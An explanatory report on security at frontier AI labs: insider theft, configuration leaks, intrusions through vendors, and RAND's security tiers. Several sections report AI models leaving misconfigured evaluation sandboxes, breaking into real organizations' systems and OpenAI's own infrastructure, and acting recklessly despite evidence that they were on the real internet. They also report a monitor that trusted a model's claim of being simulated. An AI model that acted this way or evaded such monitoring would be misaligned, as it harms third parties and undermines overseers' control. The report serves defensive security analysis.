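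Someone who uses a real name can also pass a background check, because it covers only what the person has already done. Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, and he made his first upload three years later. His contacts with Rongshu began after that. No check at hiring could have found them, though a periodic review of his outside business interests might have.

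Alfozan's public record would have impressed most employers. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* reports that his LinkedIn profile listed a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about five years at Meta, and a partnership at a venture capital firm in Riyadh from 2023. A careful investigator might have asked about the Riyadh role, but it was legal and public. Contact with Saudi officials also wasn't unusual at OpenAI, which was itself meeting with them.

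Background checks are even less effective against coercion. An employee may be honest when hired and remain so until someone threatens a parent in another country. Criminal-records databases don't list family relationships, and the threat can come years after the check. Government investigators for security clearances ask about relatives abroad, foreign contacts and debts, and may ask again later, but they still depend heavily on the employee answering truthfully.

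### Why both views claim insiders

Advocates of putting basic security first can point out that access limits and logging work even when no one knows the insider's motive. A locked conference room, for example, keeps out both tinkerers and spies. At Google, the most useful improvement would have been a prompt search of its existing logs, which would have taken an investigator a few hours. Neither case required knowledge of how an intelligence service operates.

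Advocates of planning for state attackers from the start can answer that recruiting an employee is one of the oldest methods of espionage. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. Prosecutors accused a second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar conduct, but he had left the country before they could charge him, according to The Straits Times. Both men had ordinary jobs, and a state allegedly used the access those jobs gave them. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates, below its two state tiers, which fits a disgruntled employee better than one backed by a government.

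A trained government agent would probably not upload files from China, return to look behind the television, or leave a recorder in a bag with his own identification. A government can pay more than a startup and wait for years. It can also recruit a second employee, which would defeat a rule that two people must approve a sensitive step. The public cases may make insiders look easier to catch than they are, because careful insiders don't end up in court.

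*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), suggests that labs report on an insider's means, motive and opportunity, which is a useful way to divide the work. Vetting and records of security violations concern motive, while access limits and monitoring concern opportunity. It also notes that insiders may collaborate with foreign governments or criminal organizations, and that a lab's internal AI models can help them do more damage. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms and calendars, which would be a modest example of such help.

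Under this division, most of the work on opportunity is basic security, which a lab can begin immediately. Work on motive becomes much harder when the motive comes from a state. It calls for people who know how intelligence services recruit, which is one reason labs have begun hiring from intelligence agencies. The routine check that found OpenAI's recorder falls between basic security and state-level defense. It needs no special building, but searching rooms for hidden devices is more common at embassies than at software companies.

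Strict control over who entered that room, and with what equipment, would have mattered more than expensive construction, which might not have helped. Soundproof walls stop people outside from listening, but they don't stop a recorder inside. Shielding could have blocked a live transmission, but the device could still have saved the audio for someone to collect later. Rooms for classified work also have strict entry rules, but a lab can adopt those rules before it builds such a room.

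### What stricter vetting costs

Some researchers who study state-level security want labs to adopt clearance-like vetting, which takes time and intrudes on private life. A candidate with offers from several labs may refuse to list debts and foreign relatives, or may take the job that starts next week. A lab that vets everyone more slowly than its competitors will lose some of the people it most wants. It would lose fewer if all the leading labs adopted similar rules, and Aschenbrenner made the same kind of argument about security slowing research.

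Questions about relatives and contacts abroad burden foreign staff more, because people who grew up abroad are more likely to answer "yes." US labs depend on these staff. The Department of Justice began its headlines announcing the two arrests with "Chinese National" and "Saudi National." A manager could easily conclude that nationality itself is the warning sign, even though a lab can't legally refuse someone a job because of it.

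Screening foreign employees for spies would work badly because most of the people flagged would be innocent. A lab might employ 2,000 foreign nationals, four of whom secretly work for a government. A program that identified three of those four and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would also put about 100 innocent employees under suspicion. These numbers are invented, and any existing program is probably less accurate. Treating nationality alone as grounds for suspicion would be far worse, since it would flag all 2,000.

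A rule of watching Saudi employees more closely would also have applied to any honest Saudi engineer in Alfozan's place, and it would have missed an agent with a different passport. It would also not help against applicants with false identities, who can choose a nationality that nobody suspects. Alfozan was the only Saudi employee at OpenAI, according to Antena 3, so watching him more closely would have done little harm, but that is clear only in hindsight.

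Suspicion of foreign staff can also make a lab less safe. If a foreign government threatens an employee's family, he needs to be able to tell the security team. If he expects to lose his job or access for reporting the threat, he has a reason to keep quiet, and the government can threaten him with that loss too. A lab that wants to hear about these threats has to show its foreign staff that reporting them will bring help.

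It would be fairer to base the depth of vetting on what a person can access. Everyone with access to the weights would face the same detailed questions, whatever their nationality, and everyone else would face fewer. This is practical for weights but much less practical for algorithmic insights and designs of the kind Ding took, which many engineers must read to do their jobs. A lab that wanted to protect this information through vetting alone would have to investigate a large part of its technical staff. Limiting copying and checking logs promptly would probably protect it better for the same money.

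## Configuration errors at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Ding and Alfozan each had to take information from their employers, but in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally put its own files on the public internet. Between January and July, Anthropic and other labs also ran hacking tests in environments they wrongly believed were disconnected from the internet.

A system's configuration is the set of choices that determine what it does, such as who can read a folder, which machines may connect to the internet and which files go into a software release. Configuration management is the work of keeping those settings as intended. A team writes down the intended settings, approves and records changes, and regularly compares the list with the running system. The comparison can catch a connection that an engineer opened for an afternoon's work and forgot to close, or a new product's default settings that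 nobody reviewed. A good check also tries to do what the settings should prevent, for example by requesting a private file without logging in.

### The draft announcement of Mythos

Anthropic uses an outside supplier's content management system to prepare posts, images and documents for its website. On March 26, 2026, Fortune told the company that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve unpublished material from this system without logging in. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (2026) that the material came to nearly 3,000 files. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX had found the files separately, and Pauwels assessed them for Fortune.

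Most of the files were unused images, banners and logos. A few were more sensitive, including details of a private retreat for the heads of large European companies and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most important was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, the model whose early version became known as Mythos Preview. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" in the draft and warned that it posed serious security risks.

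Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that its AI tools played no part. It described the material as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems a fair description of the damage, since the company would have announced the model eventually. The fault lay in a default setting that made every uploaded file public unless a user marked it private.

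iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an outsider's reconstruction, adds that Anthropic's public website did not need this open access at all. The company could therefore have switched it off without breaking anything. The same account dates the draft to March 13, so strangers could have read it for up to 13 days. How long the other files were exposed is unclear, though some had been made for much older posts.

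Anthropic first removed the draft, but the system kept old versions of its documents, and the reconstruction's writer could still read them. The writer emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on March 26 and received a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, the company had changed the setting at fault so that all access required a login.

### The source code of Claude Code

Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with AI. Programmers install the tool from a public registry, normally in a compressed form that people can barely read. Version 2.1.88 also included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the readable original on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anyone could download the archive, which held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm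 Source Map File* (2026).

Anthropic released the faulty version on March 30, and the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced his discovery on X the next day. The company promptly withdrew the version, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, so the loss was permanent after about a day of exposure.

The archive contained the software around the model, which directs how the model uses other programs and restricts what it may do, but no model weights. Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) that a competitor could study this software to improve its own products. Some programmers thought the alarm was exaggerated, because anyone determined enough could already have worked through the compressed version. But the original had the programmers' comments and meaningful names, and it revealed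 dozens of features Anthropic had built but not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) described this product roadmap as the main new information for competitors. Much of the archive was design know-how, so the loss was closer to a theft of algorithmic insights than of weights.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is accurate, since nobody had broken in, but competitors could still read the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more useful explanation on X. He wrote that the team had relied on a manual step that it should have automated better, and that such mistakes are the fault of the process and never of an individual (ITPro, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*).

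Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the usual release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. But if staff followed the normal process, that process had no effective check for this kind of file. InfoQ lists several easy checks, such as an explicit list of the files allowed in a release, or a trial run that displays the contents before publication. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025, and adding an automatic check after that leak could have prevented the second.

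### Test environments with a way out

Before releasing a model, labs test how well it can hack. They often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. To measure the model's full ability, they switch off safeguards that normally stop it from hacking. The lab then depends on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems, so a wrong network setting is far more dangerous than one on a website.

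On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had left their evaluation environments and entered the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the environments. Neither company knew the connection was open.

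In the most serious incident, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's working data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that a model had published. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic later found one from January, so Irregular's environments had left models with unintended internet access at various times over several months.

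Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. They could have tested every possible route to the internet before the exercises began, watched the logs while the models worked, or read the records more carefully afterwards. None of this requires new technology. The simplest test is to try to open an outside web page from inside the environment.

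### The search for other cases

Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test. Two days later, Anthropic began rereading the transcripts of its hacking tests, which record what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. That day it found signs of internet access and stopped all such tests. It had identified the three incidents by July 24, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. As at Google, a search found the evidence within days, after it had been in the company's own records for months.

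The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs, about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents. This rate counts only runs that harmed someone. It doesn't measure how often the environments had an open connection, which is a configuration failure even if the model never uses it.

The review also missed a case because Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January.

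Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder cases.

AI reviewers also have weaknesses. In separate work, Anthropic found that one type of monitor it had developed would have missed the incident with the harmful software, because it treated as true the model's written statement that its surroundings were simulated. The wider search did catch that incident, but the finding is still a good reason to want an outside check. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

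In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. It later concluded that its models had ignored good evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. That belief supports fixing the configuration first, because a lab can close a connection in an afternoon, while nobody yet knows how to train a model that always stops when it should.

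### OpenAI's two cases

OpenAI had one incident like Anthropic's. An environment run by Irregular was meant to be isolated, but OpenAI said "a testing-environment misconfiguration" let models reach the public internet. One model compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

The better-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, had a different cause. OpenAI ran that test itself. OpenAI (2026) said that it had not given the models direct internet access. They got out through Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software packages from outside and stores them for internal use. Fortune (2026) reported that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared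 the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) wrongly counted the Hugging Face attack among the incidents in Irregular's environments.

A review of settings could have limited the damage, even though it would not have revealed a flaw that the manufacturer itself didn't know about. A service that fetches packages from the internet is an exception to the isolation of the systems behind it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the result as an allowed dependency that became a path to the internet. A careful team would list such exceptions, restrict the addresses each one can contact, and watch its traffic more closely than that of a fully sealed machine.

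OpenAI's oversight also failed. The company conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

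The independent organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, Fortune (2026) reported. Their review therefore couldn't establish how OpenAI had handled the warnings from the preceding weeks.

### Irregular's part

Irregular had several leading labs as clients. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test, according to Willison (2026).

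In its first public response, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Irregular thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency". When the cases at OpenAI and Meta became known, it said that all three labs had experienced the same problem and that there were no open issues. It also stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment. The distinction is reasonable, since the environments had not been sealed, but it hardly excuses Irregular, which was responsible for sealing them. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. Google later confirmed that it was.

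Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had made internet access available unintentionally. A fictional target also shared its name with a real company, which Irregular attributed to "human oversight". It normally checks for such matches, but it said this real domain was not widely known. Irregular promised better documentation of its test environments, better tools for monitoring logs, and faster sharing of information with clients, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It also conceded that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind.

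Critics wanted more detail from Irregular, whose business is testing other companies' security. It gave no total number of incidents and described the affected cases with words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that the company treated many incidents as one because they shared a cause. He also noted that the promised fixes had no dates, no named people responsible and no criteria that outsiders could use to verify them.

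Irregular gave one good reason to keep some connections open. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in some of its tests for this reason, and there too a model acted against real people and projects. A test with intentional access therefore needs strict limits and someone watching, which a lab can provide only if it knows that the connection exists.

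After Anthropic's first report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since made disclosures too, but these concern the same supplier, Irregular, so they are weak evidence of how well each lab configures its own systems and better evidence of how labs supervise a supplier. Four companies trusted Irregular's environments to contain their models, and apparently none of them discovered the open connection before a model used it.

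### "Sloppy"

Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg reporters Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that many people in cybersecurity would see the failures as "sloppy". He said security companies routinely study dangerous software in sealed environments, and people expect them to keep those environments sealed. An ordinary security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps action from regulators. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the failures negligence because neither lab had initially detected the breaches itself.

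Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The day before, Anthropic had written that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it had promised stricter checks on suppliers and continuous monitoring of its tests. It also pointed out that it had found the incidents through its own review, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company might change the pace of its work to improve safety.

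Martin's word fits the open connections well, since a routine test would probably have revealed them. It is too harsh for the Artifactory flaw, though OpenAI deserves some of the same criticism for responding slowly to early signals. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing the results. But Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Bloomberg that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Labs that have not looked can't claim that they had no similar incidents.

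### How much this says about weight theft

No published account of these incidents describes a theft of weights. Anthropic said that its tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so taking over a test environment would not have given an intruder direct access to the weights. A lab may also monitor its weight servers much more closely than a fictional company's network in a test. A badly configured test therefore does not show that the weights were equally exposed.

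The incidents are more worrying as evidence of how labs verify isolation. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody noticed the unauthorized traffic at the time. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than two hours. If the systems storing model weights had a similar opening and equally poor monitoring, a thief who had already got in would have ample time to copy the weights.

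OpenAI's case came closer to the assets a thief would want, because its models compromised part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI then deactivated the research model chiefly responsible, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These are sensible precautions for a dangerous model's weights, but the fact that OpenAI added them after the incident suggests that the model had been more accessible.

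Advocates of state-level defenses can draw a different lesson, that physical separation protects against some configuration errors as well as against spies. An engineer is less likely to connect a cable to SL5's isolated network by mistake than to leave a setting open. A lab can't fully isolate the models it sells, because customers have to reach them. Even an isolated facility needs someone to confirm that it is still isolated, especially after each repair or new installation.

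A lab can start on that check long before it has such a facility. A small program inside every supposedly isolated network could try to reach an outside address every hour and raise an alarm if it succeeds. This would probably have exposed Irregular's open connections on the first day. It would have missed OpenAI's problem, because the direct route was closed and only the package service could reach the internet. To catch that, OpenAI would have needed to watch the service's traffic and investigate the first request that didn't look like a software download.

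## Vendors as the way in: Mythos Preview and the Cathedral test

Vendors gave outsiders a way into both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, separately from the open connection in Irregular's test environments that let AI models out. In April a small group used a contractor's login to reach a restricted Anthropic model. In July three security researchers got into OpenAI staff accounts through a flaw in OpenAI's discussion forum, which runs on another company's software. By early October a startup had reached Anthropic's staff messages through flaws in business software.

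Some of a lab's vendors are contractors who test models or prepare training data, and they need some access to do it. Others are software companies that supply programs for chat, payroll and sales. A lab often links these programs so that staff don't have to copy information between them. The lab can choose its vendors and limit their access, but it can't patch their software or manage their employees.

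### A guess on launch day

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it offered the model to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and dozens of other organizations to help them secure their own systems. Members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to it on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

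The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group found the model by guessing its online address from the naming patterns of earlier models. It had learned those patterns from data stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had compromised. Anthropic could have questioned Mercor about its security, but it had little influence over the tools Mercor used.

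The group apparently didn't need to break any software itself. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

Bloomberg revealed the access on April 21, after a source provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report", which suggests its own monitoring had not caught the group. By then, the group's members had been using the model regularly since launch day. They built simple websites and did no hacking, reportedly to avoid notice. A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would not flag that. Comparing the contractor's logins with its assigned work might have caught them, since that work did not include building websites.

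Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not name the vendor. Anthropic made its statement during the investigation and doesn't appear to have published a fuller conclusion. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the fault went beyond one guessable address.

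### Using a model without holding its weights

The group could send prompts to Mythos Preview and read the answers, but these accounts contain no sign that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access by canceling the credentials and search its logs for what the group had done. Canceling credentials would not have stopped someone who had copied the weights from using the model.

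Unauthorized use can still do harm. A criminal with the same login could have asked the model to find flaws in a bank's software, and would have kept the answers even after the login was canceled. A competitor could have collected answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. Lebanon24, in an Arabic summary of a Vox article, reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of using Claude to improve its models. Distillation usually takes many answers, so limiting how many each account can get makes it slower and easier to notice.

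An isolated network for the weights would not have kept this group out, because contractors and partners needed to use the model. Anthropic could have tied each login to an approved device and checked on its servers which models each contractor was allowed to use. The second check would have blocked the group even if it guessed the address correctly. Both measures fall within basic security as RAND's lower levels describe it.

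### The Cathedral test

Former employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. It gave Anthropic its findings in early October, and The Washington Post published the story on October 26, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

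According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's article, Cathedral exploited flaws in programs that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found ways in after less than 12 hours of work. Cathedral told the software's makers about the flaws but has not publicly named the products.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. Those systems also held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights.

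Accounts differ on what preceded those 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says human researchers failed for several days until Cathedral deployed its agents, which makes the agents look responsible for the success. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports Anthropic's version, in which Cathedral spent those days on Anthropic's own software and then moved to outside business tools. The change of target could explain the sudden success just as well as the change of method. Anthropic's version would also mean that its own software had held up, but only against several days of attempts, while RAND assumes that an ordinary state operation can last a year.

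### How serious it was

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. That is much faster than Google, which took 19 months in the Ding case. But "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed, and an intruder can copy a lot of text in a few hours. Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had used them. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security praised the response but told TechRadar that an independent party should check the fixes.

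Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the consequences for national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Only someone with the logs could settle that dispute. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral's account is less reliable, but Anthropic also had an intruder that left some of its activity out of its report.

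Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems remains a pressing problem for the whole industry, but he also thought the findings exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with software suppliers and that the company could have done better. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, other specialists described a lapse in basic security hygiene rather than a complex AI attack.

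A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, said that "if a bunch of kids who have just started a company can do this", the Chinese might not be far behind. But Cathedral had more money and experience than that description suggests. Investors had put $160 million into it and valued it at $1.4 billion (TechRadar mistakenly gives this as Anthropic's valuation), and one founder, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer.

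The official's reasoning is sound, because China's intelligence services can presumably do whatever a startup can. But Anthropic didn't need defenses designed for China to prevent this intrusion, since fixing the vendor connections would have blocked both China and the startup. If blocked there, an intelligence service could return to Anthropic's own software for months, whereas Cathedral stopped attacking it after a few days.

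Cathedral had a strong commercial interest in the story. At least three federal agencies had contracts with it, and the administration was working with it to model AI-related attacks, so the anonymous official spoke for one of its customers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sits on its board. Its report called the weaknesses "a wake-up call for every company in America", all of which are potential customers. The story came out hours after Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing, when it would attract the most attention. But Anthropic confirmed the central fact, that Cathedral got in. The conflict of interest is a reason to discount Cathedral's claims about what the access meant for national security.

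### Where the 72 hours came from

The Vox article that Lebanon24 summarizes also mentions ethical hackers who got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in 72 hours. The claim comes from the hackers, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI. They announced the break-in on X on September 18, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The Wall Street Journal then reported it with comments from OpenAI and an outside expert who had reviewed Hacktron's report. Mint carried the Journal's article as *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

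On July 23, the researchers found a flaw in how OpenAI's community forum processed images. The forum runs on software from an outside company, Discourse. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the flaw, using a version that Anthropic offers to vetted security specialists, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had succeeded. On the forum's server, the researchers found the tokens that keep users signed in, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers were surprised that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

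One employee's account gave the researchers access to a private code repository called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI told the Journal that the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably no weights. To prove their access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file. They said they had not read or downloaded the source code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. OpenAI found "limited reads" of descriptive data about the repository and of code changes. These accounts are roughly compatible, but a thief would have read or copied more.

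The 72 hours therefore run from when the flaw was discovered to when it was reported to OpenAI, including the wait for a better model. The work itself took only a few hours and less than $3,000 in AI fees, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). The figure comes from people who sell security services, though OpenAI confirmed both flaws and the Journal's dates fit.

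Discourse fixed its flaw the day it learned of it, and OpenAI fixed its own sign-in flaw within 14 hours. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-in flaw alone, because attacks on the forum were outside its bounty program. Real attackers can start with a vendor, but a bounty program that excludes vendors gives researchers little reason to look there.

The vendor's flaw would have done much less damage without OpenAI's mistake. A token from a public discussion forum should not have opened an employee's ChatGPT account, much less one connected to the company's code. OpenAI has since narrowed what those tokens can do. A lab can often limit the harm from a vendor's failure in the same way, without knowing which vendor will fail.

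### What staff messages are worth to a state

Cathedral reached staff messages at Anthropic, and the 2023 hacker read staff discussions at OpenAI, but neither got any model weights. How serious such a loss would be depends on what a government could learn from the messages. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights offers a way to estimate this.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues began by consulting 20 specialists around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them taken from RAND's study of weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people, listening to them or getting them to talk, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or coaxing details from a researcher at a conference. In the sixth, an attacker plants material in training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The list also includes services a lab uses and vendors with access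 to information, which are the routes in the Cathedral and Mythos Preview cases.

The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit leaked credentials, faulty configuration and weaknesses in the software supply chain, but that weak attackers would find tampering with hardware much harder. Only one participant was listed as an expert in supply chain attacks and one in AI research, so the findings on vendors and on the value of research secrets draw on very little specialist knowledge.

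RAND's study suggests asking, among other things, how compact a stolen insight is, how widely it applies and how long it will stay useful. A compact technique can easily fit in a chat message, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Researchers also tell one another what has failed. The study's interview notes describe this as important knowledge, and a rival could use it to avoid expensive dead ends.

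Messages can also help a state find its next source, because they show who works on which project and perhaps who is unhappy. A recruiter who also had the salaries and job offers that Cathedral reached would know whom to approach and how much to offer. This information would also make it easier to bribe or extort employees and to plant job candidates.

Stolen messages are also less valuable because they are fragments, and some techniques need tens of thousands of lines of code to reproduce. Many states also lack the means to use what they steal, though China has them. At the rate of progress that RAND cites, six months of new techniques would save a rival roughly 40% of its computing power if the messages contained all of them and the rival knew none already, but no lab's messages are likely to meet both conditions.

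The value also depends heavily on how long the thief can keep reading. A few hours' access gives a state many old conversations to search for anything it doesn't already know. A year's access would let it follow experiments as they succeed or fail and have its own engineers copy the successes. For a state with its own frontier program, that could be worth more than one stolen model. Early detection is therefore a large part of the defense, and Anthropic deserves credit for shutting off access the same day.

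Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five tiers of attacker. The table lists some of the measures that affect messages and vendors.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on key devices and networks |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Secure channels for sensitive research, shared only with teams that need it |
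| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments for research, audits of outside code |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Networks without internet access for research work, a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the lab |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations, plausibly | Research discussed only at approved secure sites, separate suppliers for each compartment |

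ISL2 and ISL3 would have limited how many conversations one compromised account or application could open. ISL4 would have moved much of the research off the ordinary office network, so a flaw in a sales program could not easily give access to it, but researchers would lose many of the tools they use to work together. The study allows for a lab choosing ISL2 for its insights while aiming for level 4 on its weights. Cathedral's results, with messages exposed and weights out of reach, are what one would expect from such a choice, although Anthropic has not said it made one.

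### Does cheap skill erase the tiers?

RAND sorts attackers by people, time and money because skilled attacks have been expensive. An attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker can sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. RAND gives its second tier of attacker, the professional opportunist, a total budget of $10,000, so even the cheapest of these attacks would use all of it. If an AI model can produce working attacks for a few thousand dollars, attackers with small budgets gain an ability that once belonged to syndicates and states.

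Hacktron argues from its own experience that the complexity of software protected ordinary companies for decades, because turning a flaw into a reliable attack took rare skill. It says an attacker can now hand that work to a model. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, who reviewed Hacktron's report for the Journal, estimated that until last year a few thousand people could find such flaws. Mint, citing the security company ThreatDown, reports that criminals can pay as little as $800 for illicit access to the kind of account Hacktron used.

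Hacktron's operation belongs in RAND's second tier in money and time. Three people working for three days makes at most nine days of labor, and that tier allows one person several weeks. One Claude model failed and the next succeeded a day later, which also suggests that such attacks are quickly getting easier, though this is a single comparison and the older model might have succeeded with another attempt.

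The cases still don't show weak groups doing what once only states could do. The three researchers were experienced professionals who directed the operation themselves, and Anthropic had approved their access to a less restricted model. The forum's image software was out of date, according to Tom's Hardware, so ordinary patching might have stopped the attack. The group that reached Mythos Preview apparently didn't need AI to get in. In 2023, before such models existed, someone OpenAI believed to be a private individual read its staff discussions. Small groups could already reach this sort of material, and AI now lets them do so faster and more often.

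A stronger example is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw as part of a long chain of steps. But those agents were a frontier lab's own models, running in large numbers on its computers, and few criminals can assemble anything similar yet. A small group taking weights from well-guarded servers would be much better evidence for the argument, but there is no public case of that.

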